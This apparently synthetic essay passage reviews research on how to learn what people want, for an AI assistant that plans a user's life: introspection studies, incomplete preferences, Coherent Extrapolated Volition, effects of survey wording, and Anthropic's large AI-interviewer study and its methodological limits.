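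The best evidence that people know something about their choices comes from *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025). Participants made 100 choices between homes to rent, or between films, that differed on nine attributes such as size and kitchen quality, then reported how much weight they had given each attribute. The researchers compared these reports with weights estimated from the choices. The average correlation was 0.80 and 0.86 in the two studies of homes and 0.57 for films, where 1 would be a perfect match. Around half of the participants in the home studies had used a single attribute, which is easy to report, but the correlations were still 0.75 and 0.82 without them. Outside observers who saw all of a person's choices, and were paid for accuracy, judged the weights less accurately than the person did. People were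 much vaguer about the method they had used to combine the attributes.

The two bodies of work are compatible. Morris and colleagues gave participants the list of attributes and questioned them straight after the choices. They didn't test whether people would notice an influence not on the list, such as an option's position. An assistant can probably put some trust in a user who has just compared 20 job offers and says the commute mattered more than the pay. It should put less trust in the user's account of why they took their last job.

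### When neither life ranks above the other

Even someone who knows their own mind may have no settled preference between two options. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that people's preferences are often incomplete, meaning that for some pairs of options, a person neither prefers one nor is indifferent between them. Their example is someone choosing between a democratic country where they risk severe poverty and a secure country without political freedom. The two are good and bad in such different ways that it may make no sense to rank them.

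A small improvement to one option can distinguish a gap from a tie. Suppose the assistant's user can't rank moving back to their home town against taking a post abroad, and picks each half the time when forced to choose. If the two were tied, another $500 a year at home should make the user choose home more often. With a gap, the user may still split evenly between home and abroad, even though they would choose the home town with the $500 over the home town without it 95 times out of 100. The choice formula can't represent this, because the even splits imply that all three options have equal value, while the 95% requires a difference of 2.94 between two of them. An assistant that asked only the original question would mistake the gap for a tie.

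Forced choices can also suggest a stronger preference than the person has. In Slovic's 1975 study, people first adjusted pairs of options until they found them equally attractive. When they later had to choose, they tended to take the option that was better on the more important dimension. A researcher who saw only the choices would have inferred a clear preference between options that the person had judged equal.

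One remedy is to give each option a range of values instead of a single number, and treat options with overlapping ranges as unranked. A simpler one is to let people answer that they can't compare two options. Neither remedy shows whether the person could rank the options after learning more, or what the assistant should do next.

### Judging the assistant by the standards of its role

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' proposal that an AI system should follow the norms of a good assistant is meant for hard choices, where people may have no settled preference to report. They accept scoring options for groceries or travel, where people are usually willing to trade cost against quality. In a hard choice, a good assistant would help the person make an informed decision and stay neutral about the outcome, without pretending to know which option is better. It also wouldn't assume that a preference from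 one part of life applies in another, or steer how people's values change.

They argue that developers already do something like this without describing it that way. People who rate AI responses usually judge whether a response is helpful or truthful, which means they are applying a standard rather than reporting what they would enjoy.

On this view, asking people how they want to live is still necessary, but the assistant treats their answers as evidence to interpret, not as a target to maximise. The assistant can do its job well even if the user is inconsistent or cannot rank two lives. Developers would also have to ask everyone the system affects how a good assistant should behave.

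People may disagree about the standards an AI assistant should follow. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reply that agreeing on standards is much easier than agreeing on a ranking of every possible outcome. Where an assistant has little effect on others, each person can have one that works their own way. Otherwise, designers could use the standards people would hypothetically agree to. The reply is convincing for an assistant that manages a household calendar. Relying on hypothetical agreement is less convincing, because somebody has to guess what people would accept, and answers about standards may depend on the wording of the question as much as answers about bets do.

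### Asking what people find worth attending to

Defenders of "thick" values still interview people, but ask what they pay attention to when making meaningful choices. *Full-Stack Alignment* describes an approach that defines a value as a criterion that someone uses in choosing and that matters for its own sake. Getting rich wouldn't usually qualify, because people want money for other things. Asked how a chatbot should advise a Christian girl considering an abortion, people might rank the outcomes or offer a political slogan. If the interviewer instead asks what they would pay attention to in choosing their words, they might say whether the words were kind or supportive. These interviews are used to build a "moral graph", a map of which values people consider wiser than others.

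An assistant using this approach would ask its user about a particular evening that went well and what they noticed. The user might say that their daughter started talking once nobody was in a hurry. This answer is more useful than "more time with my family" because it suggests that one unhurried dinner could be better than three rushed ones.

Nisbett and Wilson's work is the obvious challenge to this approach, because people may name whatever sounds like a good thing to attend to. Morris and colleagues' finding that people could say which attributes had mattered to them partly answers this objection. A value also doesn't have to be the cause of a past choice, since someone who has acted impatiently can still sincerely want to be guided by patience. But an assistant would then have to treat the stated value as an aspiration, not as a prediction of what the user will do.

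Thick values are also open to a charge of bias, because somebody has to decide what counts as a value. *Full-Stack Alignment* raises the same problem with attempts to clean up preferences, which depend on outside judgments about what counts as "full information". It defends thick values by comparing them to a grammar, which restricts the form of a sentence without dictating what anyone says. It adds that preference methods need a theory too, since nobody can ask about every possible comparison and the choice of questions already reflects a view of what matters. That last point seems right, but the grammar comparison is weaker, because a rule that excludes wealth and admits kindness restricts content as well as form. The paper describes thick models as "still mostly theoretical".

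### Asking what people would want if they knew more

*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) distinguishes what people want now from what they would want on reflection. In its opening example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Giving him box A would follow his request without helping him. Yudkowsky proposed that a superintelligent machine should act on what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and were closer to the people they wished to be, wherever those wishes agreed. Tarleton (2010), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, presents this as an alternative that avoids the difficulties of programming one particular moral theory into a machine.

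Yudkowsky names three things that limit such a forecast. Spread is how unpredictable the person's future wishes are. Muddle is how much they contradict themselves. The student who chose one bet and priced the other higher seems to be an example. Distance is how hard it would be to explain the forecast to the person as they are today.

Yudkowsky's critics argue that reflection may not lead people to a single set of values. The LessWrong Wiki's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* lists the possibility that human values won't converge as a main problem, and reports that Yudkowsky considered the proposal obsolete almost as soon as it was published. One person's reflection can also lead to different values. If the form of a question can reverse a choice between two bets, the order in which someone hears the arguments might decide which life they end up wanting. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues add that preferences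 can change without becoming better informed, as when someone's values drift or they deliberately take up a new way of life.

Yudkowsky answers that when spread and muddle are too high, the machine should leave the question open, call a programmer or shut down safely rather than guess. It should also require much stronger evidence to push people towards something than to stop them from doing something they would regret. This makes the proposal safer, but it gives no guidance on a choice like the one between the home town and the post abroad.

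Yudkowsky's proposal suggests giving people the relevant facts before accepting their answers about how they want to live. He sets stricter limits for ordinary helpers than for superintelligent machines. A friend shouldn't extrapolate beyond what the person would readily agree with, and if Fred, the person being helped, has heard the argument and still disagrees, "that settles it". A calendar assistant can work the same way. If its user is considering a job with a four-day week, it can mention the 90-minute commute and say that it expects them to turn the job down. If they still want the job, it can send the application.

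## Surveys that ask people how they want to live

In 1965, Hadley Cantril, an American social researcher, published the best-known early survey of how people want to live. Interviewers in more than a dozen countries asked people to describe in their own words the best future they could imagine for themselves, and then the worst. They then showed each person a picture of a ladder. The top stood for the best life the person had described and the bottom for the worst, and the person pointed to the rung they were on.

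Cantril called this a self-anchoring scale, because each person decides what its two ends mean. A World Database of Happiness entry on Kilpatrick and Cantril (1960) records an earlier trial with 100 American adults, in which the top rung was "the best possible life for you". The same rung can therefore mean different things to different people. One person on rung 6 might be short of money, while another earns plenty but never sees their children.

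The descriptions distinguish these two people. Cantril's team sorted the descriptions into a common set of concerns, and one description could count under several. In most countries people talked mainly about their standard of living, family and health. Large political questions came up much less often.

The ladder stayed in use longer than the open questions. Gallup, the polling company, uses it in its World Poll of more than 150 countries but leaves out the open questions. People presumably still picture a best possible life before they pick a rung, but the poll doesn't record what they pictured.

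### What the ladder brings to mind

August Nilsson, then a PhD student at Lund University, led an experiment published in 2024 that asked people what they had pictured. About 1,600 British adults each answered one of five versions of the question, then wrote five short descriptions of what each end of the scale meant to them and said which level they would like to be at. The researchers counted how many of the words appeared in standard dictionaries of words about power and money.

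| Version of the question | Words about power or money at the top of the scale |
|---|---|
| Original ladder, "best possible life" | 17% |
| Same wording without the ladder | 11% |
| No ladder and no "top" or "bottom" | 7% |
| "Most harmonious life" instead of "best possible life" | 5% |

The fifth version asked about the happiest possible life, and people who answered it also mentioned power and money less than people who saw the ladder. Those who saw the ladder tended to write about being rich or upper class. Those who didn't still mentioned money, but more often as security and comfort. The harmony version elicited answers about relationships, time with family and work-life balance, which is close to what the person with the assistant asked for.

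The result has limits. Most of the words people wrote about the ladder had nothing to do with power or money, and there is no outside standard for how much of either a good description of a life should contain. The researchers recruited the first two groups a month before the other three, so only one drop in the table, from 17% to 11%, compares the original ladder with a group recruited at the same time. All the participants were British.

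Nilsson and colleagues also found that fewer than a third of the people who saw the ladder wanted to be on the top rung. The average preferred level was 8.4 with the ladder and 8.9 without it. This is odd if the top is by definition the best life for that person. Part of the reason may be that people read the top as great wealth and didn't want it, but most people in the other groups also chose a level below 10, and the researchers couldn't explain why. An assistant that treated every higher rung as an improvement for its user would be making an assumption that most of these people didn't share.

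Even the numbers printed on a scale can affect the answers. Schwarz and Hippler (1990), in *Response alternatives*, describe a survey that asked German adults how successful they had been in life, on an 11-point scale from "not at all successful" to "extremely successful". When the points ran from 0 to 10, 34% placed themselves at the midpoint or lower. When they ran from −5 to +5, only 13% did. Follow-up experiments suggested that people took "not at all successful" to mean a lack of success when it appeared next to a 0, but failure when it appeared next to a −5.

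Answer options also give people an idea of what is normal. In another German study, 16% of people reported watching at least two and a half hours of television a day when the options started at "up to half an hour", compared with 38% when they started at "up to two and a half hours". People given the lower range of options also said they were less satisfied with the variety of their free-time activities, apparently because the options made their viewing look high. Schwarz (1993), in *Judgement in a social context*, reports that the effect on reported viewing disappeared when researchers gave people a reason to distrust the options, for example by telling students that the scale came from a survey of the elderly.

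Users may say they want fewer evenings at home each week if an assistant gives them the choices "none", "one" and "two or more" than if the choices go up to seven.

### Asking what makes life meaningful

*What Makes Life Meaningful?* (2021), by the American polling organisation Pew Research Center, reports how nearly 19,000 adults in 17 advanced economies answered an open-ended question. In 16 of these economies, interviewers telephoned representative samples in the spring of 2021 and asked, "What aspects of your life do you currently find meaningful, fulfilling or satisfying?" They wrote down the answers, and researchers sorted them into topics using a codebook.

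In 14 of the 17 places, more people mentioned family than anything else. Health came first in Spain, material well-being in South Korea and society in Taiwan. The agreement among the other places is impressive because they are very different societies and nobody had suggested family to the respondents.

Still, the question asked about people's current lives rather than the lives they wanted. A parent who is home every night and one who is home twice a month might both mention their children, and both would count once under family. Someone who has lost touch with their family might not mention it at all, though it could be what they most want to change. Cantril's questions about hopes and fears would be more likely to reveal that wish.

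Pew Research Center also worded the question differently for Americans, asking what they found meaningful and adding, "What keeps you going and why?" Some of the difference between Americans and everyone else could come from that extra question, which seems to invite people to talk about what gets them through hard times.

People also skip some open questions much more often than others. In *Why do some open-ended survey questions result in higher item nonresponse rates than others?*, Pew reports that 3% of Democrats and Democratic leaners skipped a question about whom they wanted as the party's presidential candidate, while 52% of respondents skipped one asking for further ways to reduce racial inequality. Many people had probably never thought about the second question. "How do you want to live?" seems closer to that one, at least for people with little time to answer.

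### The same question with and without a list

To measure how a list of answers changes what people say, researchers give the list to a random half of a sample and let the other half answer in their own words. The American survey researchers Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser did this in the 1970s as part of a programme of over 200 experiments in 34 surveys (Schuman and Presser, 1984, *Experiments in Question Wording, Form, and Context in Attitude Surveys, 1971-1980*).

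In one experiment, researchers asked people what was the most important thing for children to learn to prepare them for life. When people chose from a list of answers that included "to think for themselves", 61.5% picked it. Without a list, only 4.6% gave an answer that fitted that category.

*The Effect of the Question on Survey Responses* (Kalton and Schuman, 1982) describes another experiment, which was about work and so is closer to the decisions the assistant has to make. Half the people saw a card with five features of a job and picked the one they most preferred. The others heard "What would you most prefer in a job?" and answered in their own words.

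| Feature | Picked from the card | Volunteered something comparable |
|---|---|---|
| Important work, feeling of accomplishment | 59.1% | 21.3% |
| Chances for advancement | 17.2% | 1.8% |
| High income | 12.4% | Almost the same |
| No danger of being fired | 7.2% | Almost the same |
| Short hours, lots of free time | 3.0% | Somewhat lower |

Nearly 60% of the answers to the open-ended question fitted none of the five features on the card. Many people said they wanted pleasant work, good conditions or simply a job they liked. Yet almost everyone who saw the card picked something from it, so a researcher with only the card would have had no sign that it left out what many people would have said.

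Schuman and Presser suspected that their list was a bad one, so they wrote a new one based on the free answers and ran the experiment twice more. The new list still covered only 58% of the answers people gave without a list, and the open and closed questions still produced different percentages for the answers they had in common.

The form of the question also changed which groups seemed to differ. Men were more likely than women to value pay and advancement when they chose from the card, but not when they answered freely. This matters because survey analysts often distrust raw percentages but trust comparisons between groups, assuming that any distortion affects both groups equally. Kalton and Schuman conclude that this assumption is often reasonable but doesn't always hold.

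Pew Research Center found a similar pattern when it asked American voters which issue had mattered most in their choice for president in 2008. When the question listed five issues, 58% chose the economy, compared with 35% when people answered in their own words. Only 8% of the voters shown the list gave an answer that wasn't on it, while 43% of those who answered freely did.

### Suggested answers and obvious ones

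One explanation for the gap is that lists suggest answers. It is easier to recognise an idea than to come up with it, so a parent who would never have thought of independence may see it on the card and agree that it matters. If so, 61.5% is too high as a measure of what parents think about. A list also discourages answers that aren't on it. Schwarz and Hippler note that people rarely use an "other" option even when they have one, which Schwarz attributes to "other" being a strange answer in an ordinary conversation.

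The second explanation is that people answering freely leave out what they take for granted. Schwarz gives the example of being asked what you did today. Hardly anyone would say that they took a shower and got dressed, though most would tick both on a list. In conversation, people try to say something the listener doesn't already know. They may also be unsure what kind of answer the questioner wants, and a list clears that up. If so, the 4.6% figure is too low, because many parents want their children to think for themselves but considered it too obvious to say.

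Schwarz thinks the second explanation matters more in opinion questions. He allows some role for the first, since less educated people are more likely to decline an open question but answer the closed one. The experiments can't settle this because, as Kalton and Schuman point out, a split sample can show that two forms give different results without showing which form is better.

Some indirect evidence favours closed questions, and some favours open ones. In the later job experiments, people with more education were less likely to pick security from the list, but the free answers showed no clear trend. Schuman and Presser took evidence of this kind to suggest that well-made closed questions sometimes classify people more accurately. *Do Open-Ended Questions Measure "Salient" Issues?* (Geer, 1991) tested whether people's free answers reflect concerns that are important to them and found that,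 on balance, they do. Both results can be true, because free answers can reflect important concerns and still leave out others.

The omissions are a practical problem for an assistant. The user who asked for a calmer life didn't mention that they still have to pay the mortgage or would like to stay in the same city. A checklist would reveal the mortgage, but someone who has never wanted to exercise might also tick "regular exercise" because it sounds good.

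Schuman and Presser advised using both open and closed questions. Effortmark's *Book review* (2011) quotes their conclusion that the results "fail to provide strong support for the superiority of open questions", but also that dropping open questions altogether would be a serious mistake. They recommend starting with open questions, building lists from the answers, and asking people "why" after an important closed question. In *Method and Meaning in Polls and Surveys* (2008), Schuman adds that open questions constrain answers too, often without the researcher noticing. He warns equally against taking percentages literally and against the cynical view that a pollster can get any answer they like.

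This suggests that an assistant could first ask the user to describe a good week, and then show a list of things people often forget to mention. If the user saw the list first, it could influence the description. If the user brought up dinner at home unprompted but ticked "living near my parents" only after seeing it on the list, the assistant would know that both matter but not yet which matters more.

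### Asking what something is worth

Environmental economists have the same dispute about contingent valuation, which estimates the value of things nobody buys, such as a clean river, by asking people what they would pay for them. Early studies asked an open question, "How much would you pay?" Since the 1980s, researchers have mostly preferred to name one price and ask for a yes or no.

A yes-or-no answer gives very little information about any one person, so researchers vary the price from person to person. Suppose 80% of people accept $5, 50% accept $20 and 15% accept $60. Half would then pay at least $20, so $20 is the median value. Respondents never have to name a figure. They only accept or refuse a price, as they do in shops.

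The two forms often give different values. *Which response format reveals the truth about donations to a public good?* notes that several earlier studies found lower values with the open question. The researchers then compared the forms in four conditions, with some people actually paying for an environmental good and others only saying what they would pay. The form of the question affected the values far more when the payment was imaginary.

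That result fits the idea that people rely on cues in the question when nothing is at stake. They may take a named price as a hint of what is reasonable, and some tend to agree with whatever a questioner says. Schuman and Presser found a clear case of this tendency to agree in a survey about crime. When asked whether individuals were more to blame for crime than social conditions, 59.6% of people agreed. Only 43.2% of a separate group disagreed with the opposite statement. Without a tendency to agree, the two figures should have matched.

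The yes-or-no form doesn't always give the higher value, though. In *Consequentiality, Elicitation Formats, and the Willingness-To-Pay for Green Electricity*, Andor, Frondel and Horvath asked about 6,000 German households what they would pay for green electricity, and the open question tended to produce higher bids. They also took into account whether people believed their answers would influence policy, since that belief can affect how seriously people treat an imaginary payment. Because the direction of the gap varies, adding a fixed percentage to open answers can't correct them.

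A third approach is to work up or down through a series of amounts. The starting amount can affect the answers even when the question is factual. Kalton and Schuman describe a telephone survey that asked about family income this way. When the interviewer started at $5,000 and went up until the person said no, 37.5% reported an income of $15,000 or more. When the interviewer started at $25,000 and went down until the person said yes, 63.7% did. People presumably have a better idea of their income than of what an evening at home is worth to them.

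An assistant could easily make the same mistake. If it asks whether its user would give up 2% of their pay to finish at four, then 4%, and so on until they refuse, it may get a smaller figure than if it starts at 30% and works down. It could ask in both directions and treat the gap between the answers as a measure of how unsure the user is. The comparison of real and imaginary payments suggests that letting the user try it would be better still. If the employer agrees, a month of finishing early on slightly less pay would probably be better evidence of what the user wants than any number of hypothetical offers.

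### What people mention and what they would give up for it

Open surveys are good at showing which concerns come to mind first. Schwarz and Hippler recommend them for that purpose, and recommend lists when a researcher wants people to weigh a large set of issues. Pew's result gives an assistant a sensible first guess that a new user will care about family, but it doesn't show how much money, or how much of anything else they value, a particular user would give up for more time with theirs.

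In the job experiment, only 3% of people picked short hours and free time as the feature they most preferred. This doesn't show that workers don't care about free time, because each person could pick only one feature. Someone who put accomplishment first might still give up a tenth of their salary for a free Friday, and someone who put free time first might refuse to give up anything for it. A ranking doesn't measure what people would give up for each feature, however many people take part, though it is easy to read it that way.

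Contingent valuation asks people about trade-offs, but their answers depend on the form of the question, especially when nobody has to pay. We would expect this if people partly construct their preferences while answering, as Slovic argued. The order in which concerns come to mind may depend less on how the question is asked, but an assistant that knows only this order can't tell whether someone would prefer a four-day week or a 10% raise.

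Follow-up questions would help with part of this. An interviewer who hears "more time with my family" could ask what the person has already turned down to get it. Schuman writes that polls can seldom afford many such questions. He suggests random probing, in which interviewers ask each person to explain only a few randomly chosen answers. The limit is mostly the cost of interviewers, which AI interviews could remove.

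## What people tell an AI interviewer they want

For one week in December 2025, Anthropic invited people with a personal account on Claude.ai, its chatbot service, to talk about their hopes for AI with Anthropic Interviewer, a version of Claude instructed to conduct interviews. It asked the kind of follow-up questions that Schuman thought polls could seldom include. According to Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI*, published in March 2026, 80,508 people in 159 countries took part, in 70 languages. The company believes this is the largest qualitative study to date. The biggest earlier ones it found had about 60,000 participants each.

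Each interview took 10 to 15 minutes. According to Anthropic, researchers set a study's goals, Claude drafts the questions, and the researchers revise them. Claude then asks everyone the main questions, with follow-ups based on each person's answers. After the December interviews, classifiers built on Claude sorted the text of the transcripts into categories.

### The magic-wand question

One participant posted a transcript online titled *anthropic research subject #80,508*. Claude first asked what they had last used a chatbot for, and they said writing code for a startup and rewording a social media post. Claude then asked what they would choose if they could wave a magic wand and have AI help with anything in their life. They wanted help with researching, organising and planning. Anthropic's report words the question slightly differently, as "If you could wave a magic wand, what would AI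 do for you?"

| What people most wanted from AI | Share |
|---|---|
| Professional excellence (AI does the routine work, they do the interesting work) | 18.8% |
| Personal transformation (growth, health, emotional support) | 13.7% |
| Life management (schedules, chores, mental load) | 13.5% |
| Time freedom (family, friends, hobbies, rest) | 11.1% |
| Financial independence | 9.7% |
| Societal transformation (disease, poverty, climate) | 9.4% |
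| Entrepreneurship | 8.7% |
| Learning and growth | 8.4% |
| Creative expression | 5.6% |

The remaining 1% didn't describe a wish. Anthropic groups life management, time freedom and financial independence together and concludes that roughly a third of people wanted to make room for life. The person who asked their assistant for a calmer life would fit in this group.

Both wordings ask what AI should do, which is narrower than asking how someone wants to live. Someone who loses their evenings to a demanding manager has little reason to mention the manager, because AI can't replace that manager. Claude's introduction also asked people not to share private matters such as health details or identifiable information about others, which could discourage someone from explaining what is wrong at home. People who have just described their last use of a chatbot, often a work task, may also still be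 thinking about work when they are asked the magic wand question.

### From faster e-mail to time with family

Many people started by talking about productivity, but other priorities came up when Claude asked what getting their wish would make possible. According to Anthropic's summary, people who began with automating e-mail went on to say they wanted to spend more time with family. A white-collar worker in Colombia said that being more efficient had let them cook with their mother the previous Tuesday instead of finishing tasks.

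This is the study's most useful result for an assistant, because an assistant that knew only that its user wanted less e-mail might clear the inbox and then schedule another meeting in the hour this freed.

However, the article doesn't say how many people changed direction. The 11.1% under time freedom includes anyone who asked for time straight away. Claude asked follow-up questions in every interview, so there is no comparison group to show what people would have said without them.

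The follow-up question may also have produced some of the answers. People asked what faster e-mail would make possible will probably name something other than e-mail, and family is a respectable choice. Nisbett and Wilson's studies suggest that people who have to give reasons often pick plausible ones. But the question didn't push everyone toward the same answer, since professional excellence remained the largest category and almost one person in ten ended up in the financial independence category.

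Readers can't easily judge how leading the questions were. Cotter, De and Kumar (2026), in *Qualitative Researchers Point Out The Limitations of AI's Contributions*, note that Anthropic didn't specify the prompts or hypotheses it gave the system for generating follow-ups. Two people who both wanted faster e-mail may also have been asked different follow-ups. Gårdhus, Vitsakis and colleagues (2026), in *AInterviewer*, argue that letting a model word the questions freely makes interviews harder to compare. Their interviewing platform can ask the main questions word for word and leave only the follow-ups to the model.

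### One category per person

Claude gave each person one primary category for their hopes but as many categories as applied for their concerns. The percentages in the table depend heavily on that rule. Half of all respondents mentioned saving time as a benefit of AI somewhere in the interview, but Claude put only 11.1% under time freedom. A third mentioned learning, and Claude put 8.4% under learning and growth.

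The categories also overlap. Anthropic's example of life management is a Danish manager who said that if AI took over the mental load, it would give back "undivided attention". That could as easily count as time freedom. So 11.1% is the share of people whose main wish the classifier judged to be time, and it is a poor estimate of how many people want more time.

The counting method also affects the figures for concerns. Unreliability was the most common concern, at 26.7%, when the classifier looked at answers to the question about concerns. The figure was 37% when Anthropic counted everyone who discussed unreliability substantively anywhere in the interview.

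Anthropic's main article doesn't report how often the classifiers agreed with human readers, and the details of the method are in an appendix. Geiecke and Jaravel (2025) tested a similar system in *Conversations at Scale*. A language model read one transcript at a time and answered a yes-or-no question about one topic, with a sentence of justification. Its labels correlated with human coders' labels 84% as strongly as different human coders' labels correlated with each other. That is a good result, but answering a yes-or-no question about one topic is easier than choosing the main wish from nine that overlap.

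Another way to check a classifier is to ask the people whose answers it sorted. *AI-Assisted Conversational Interviewing* (Barari, Angbazo and colleagues, 2025) did this in a web survey of 1,800 American adults. A chatbot sorted each answer as it arrived and asked some participants whether it had picked the right category. When it proposed a category, participants agreed 92% to 96% of the time, depending on the question. Human coders reading a sample of the answers agreed with the chatbot only 61% to 91% of the time. The coders thought 10% to 40% of answers fitted none of the categories, but under 5% of respondents chose "none of the above".

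Barari and colleagues attribute the difference to people's tendency to agree, which Schuman and Presser had found in their survey about crime. An assistant that asks "So you'd like more time with your family, is that right?" will probably get a yes, whether or not it has understood. Asking the user to choose between two readings of what they said would be a harder test of its understanding.

At five minutes a transcript, one person would need more than three years of full-time work to read all 80,508 interviews. A Financial Times column carried by The Irish Times in November 2026 warned that researchers may end up neither conducting the interviews nor reading the answers, and receive only a smooth machine summary. Anthropic did have a small team of researchers analyse the de-identified responses, and people reviewed the published quotations.

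### Who was answering, and who was asking

All 80,508 people already used Claude and chose to take part, so the 81% who said that AI had already taken a step towards their vision came from a group that had found a reason to keep using it. About 23,000 of the participants were in North America and 15,000 in Western Europe, together nearly half the total, compared with about 2,000 in sub-Saharan Africa.

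Anthropic acknowledges this, and also notes that Claude asked about hopes first and then about concerns that ran counter to them. This order may have led people to dwell on the positive and on tensions between the two, and they may have put less effort into the later questions. Anthropic argues that if question order explained why the same people voiced a hope and its matching fear, the overlap should have been about equally strong for every pair. Instead it ranged from 1.6 to 3.0 times what chance would produce. That is a fair answer about the pairing, but it doesn't show that the percentages in the table would hold if the questions came in a different order.

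Anthropic's second report on the same interviews, *What 81,000 people told us about the economics of AI* (2026), often relied on what people happened to mention, because Claude hadn't asked directly about many of the things the researchers wanted to measure. For example, 42% of people gave no clear indication of whether AI made them more productive. This limitation applies to any open interview. Anthropic recommends confirming the findings with structured surveys.

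People might also be politer about AI when Claude interviews them inside Claude.ai than they would be to a stranger, since they are customers talking to the company's product. Anthropic (2025) raised a similar concern after a trial with 1,250 professionals, who knew that an AI system was interviewing them about AI. In that trial, 65% described AI's main role in their work as helping them with tasks and 35% as doing tasks for them. Records of actual Claude use showed an almost even split, 47% to 49%. The two groups were different people, and some may have reworked Claude's output after the chat ended, so the gap doesn't prove that anyone misdescribed their habits. Almost all participants (97.6%) rated their satisfaction with the interview at 5 or more out of 7, but that mostly shows that they found it pleasant.

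Later studies could check such gaps more directly. The terms for interviews completed after 23 March 2026 allow Anthropic to combine people's answers with aggregated summaries of how they use Claude, and to compare what the same person says in different interviews.

Cotter and colleagues object to calling AI interviews qualitative research. They argue that a good interviewer draws on their own life and reflects on how it affects the conversation. Someone who grew up poor, for example, may talk more freely about debt to a person with a similar background. A machine has no background to share and can't reflect on its influence, so in their view it can collect qualitative data but can't do qualitative inquiry.

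Their point about background is plausible, but a human listener can also make people less frank. The same Financial Times column describes a British survey of working life in which, in 2024, 14% of people interviewed face to face said they were dissatisfied with their job, compared with 23% of those who answered online. Nesta, a British innovation agency, has tried AI interviewers for several years. Its chief technology officer reports that people sceptical of AI give them short answers, while others find it easier to share experiences when they aren't looking another person in the eye. People who would otherwise be speaking a second language say much more to the AI than they did face to face.

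### The same company asks with a list

In November and December 2025, Anthropic also ran an ordinary survey, the first wave of a series called Public Record. The polling company YouGov questioned 51,993 people aged 16 and over from its online panel in the United States, then weighted the answers to match the population by state, age, gender, education and race (Anthropic, 2026). Unlike the interviews, the survey included people who never use AI. Weighting can't correct for whatever makes someone join an online panel, but this is a much better sample of the public than a company's volunteers.

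The survey used structured questions. People picked their top three hopes for AI from a list of 17 and rated how worried they were about each of 20 possible harms on a five-point scale.

Curing diseases such as cancer was the most common hope, with 48% of people putting it in their top three. Helping people with disabilities followed at 36%, and 23% chose "making life easier in general". In the interviews, cures were counted under societal transformation, a category that included only 9.4% of people in total. This gap doesn't show that Claude users care less about cancer, because the magic-wand question asked what AI would do "for you", the classifier kept one wish per person instead of three, and interviewees weren't shown a list that included cancer.

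The survey and the interviews can be compared more closely on worries. In the survey, 64% of people were worried about job loss, while 22.3% of interviewees brought up jobs or the economy. Part of the gap comes from the sample, since Americans who use AI every day at work were less worried than those who never use it. But 54% of these daily users were still worried, while only 24.6% of the North Americans Claude interviewed brought up the topic. The form of the question probably explains much of the rest. The survey counted anyone who was at least "somewhat worried" about an item on a list, while the interviews counted only people who thought of it themselves. Schuman and Presser's split samples showed the same kind of gap half a century ago. The survey therefore doesn't provide the confirmation Anthropic asked for.

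### Comparing AI and human interviewers

None of this shows whether Claude was a good interviewer, because no human interviewer questioned the same people. Guven, Gårdhus and colleagues (2026) made such a comparison on a small scale in *Can AI interview?*. They randomly assigned 41 university students to a typed interview with either a small language model or one of two trained but non-expert people. All the interviewers followed the same guide on how students seek help with their studies.

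Students wrote about 65% more text in the AI interviews than in the human ones, averaging 3,244 characters compared with 1,968. The interviews took about the same time, but the model needed only 3 seconds to come up with a question and the humans needed 39, so the model asked 31 questions and the humans 14. Individual answers were shorter with the AI, at 112 characters compared with 150, but the study was small and this difference could be due to chance.

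Two coders who didn't know whether an AI or a human had done each interview rated a sample of answers from 1 to 5. Almost every answer was on topic in both groups. Specificity, meaning concrete detail about the student's own experience, averaged 3.6 with the AI and 3.8 with the humans. The study was too small to rule out a human advantage of up to about 0.7 points. The clearest evidence against the AI is that five of the 20 students it interviewed pressed a button to skip questions, 22 times in all, while no student did so with a human. Guven and colleagues can't say whether the students felt less obliged to answer a machine or were tired of its questions.

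Geiecke and Jaravel compared more kinds of interview, on topics including climate change, housing, careers and what makes life meaningful. Eight doctoral students in sociology graded the transcripts without being told who or what had conducted each interview. They judged each interviewer against what a human expert could have achieved in half an hour, first by typed chat and then in person. A grade of 3 meant an average expert and 5 meant the best.

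| Interview | Grade against an expert using chat | Grade against an expert in person |
|---|---|---|
| Human, face to face | 3.6 | 3.6 |
| Human, typed chat | 2.8 | 2.3 |
| AI, typed chat | 3.2 | 2.8 |
| AI, by voice | 3.9 | 3.4 |

Each row is based on only 15 to 17 transcripts, so differences of a few tenths mean little. In an earlier round, 20 typed AI interviews averaged 2.95, and none received a 5. Still, the pattern suggests that typing holds human interviewers back, which would help explain why the AI did so well against them in Guven and colleagues' chat experiment. It also suggests that an assistant might learn more by talking with its user than by typing. The AI interviewers in these experiments ran on older models, and current ones may do better.

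### Longer answers and better ones

Another, much cheaper alternative to an interview is an empty text box. Geiecke and Jaravel asked 466 Americans, sampled to match the population, what gives their lives meaning. People interviewed by an AI wrote 142% more words than those given text boxes, were more confident in their answers, and, according to trained sociologists, gave a deeper understanding of their views. Pets, which someone writing a list of answers in advance could easily have left out, came up about as often as religion and spirituality.

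Word counts can overstate how much follow-up questions add. In Barari and colleagues' survey, one group answered open questions without follow-ups, and another got at most one follow-up per question asking them to say more. On the two opinion questions, the follow-ups made answers substantially more specific and more likely to include a reason. But the added words were similar to those other respondents were already using, which suggests that people more often elaborated on a point than raised a new one. Interviews with follow-ups took 6 minutes instead of 3, and the first follow-up raised the dropout rate by 2 to 3 percentage points.

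Tailoring follow-up questions to each person may matter less than asking them at all. Geiecke and Jaravel describe an experiment in which Cuevas and colleagues compared a language model that tailored its follow-ups with a version that asked everyone the same ones. People preferred the tailored version, but their answers weren't measurably richer. Geiecke and Jaravel's own results are more favourable to AI interviewers, but they compared theirs with text boxes, which have no follow-ups.

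*What Makes a Good Response?* (Ivey, Field and Xiao, 2026) directly tested whether length is a sign of quality, using 343 interviews from 14 completed research projects, all with human interviewers. A language model rated how much each of 16,940 answers had contributed to its project's published findings, and its ratings matched those of human readers about as well as the readers matched one another. Length barely predicted an answer's contribution. With other qualities held equal, an answer one standard deviation longer than average scored only 0.05 standard deviations higher. The figure was 0.54 for relevance to the research question and 0.14 for showing why something mattered to the person. Relevance has a built-in advantage, since published findings are mostly answers to the research question, but that doesn't explain why length predicted so little.

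The extra text from AI interviews is therefore useful when the questions address what researchers need to learn. For the calendar assistant, they need to learn which invitations it should accept and which jobs it should pursue. An answer like "Not after five on days when my daughter is home" would help it more than ten minutes of talk about what family means.

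## Predicting a person's choices from words and from examples

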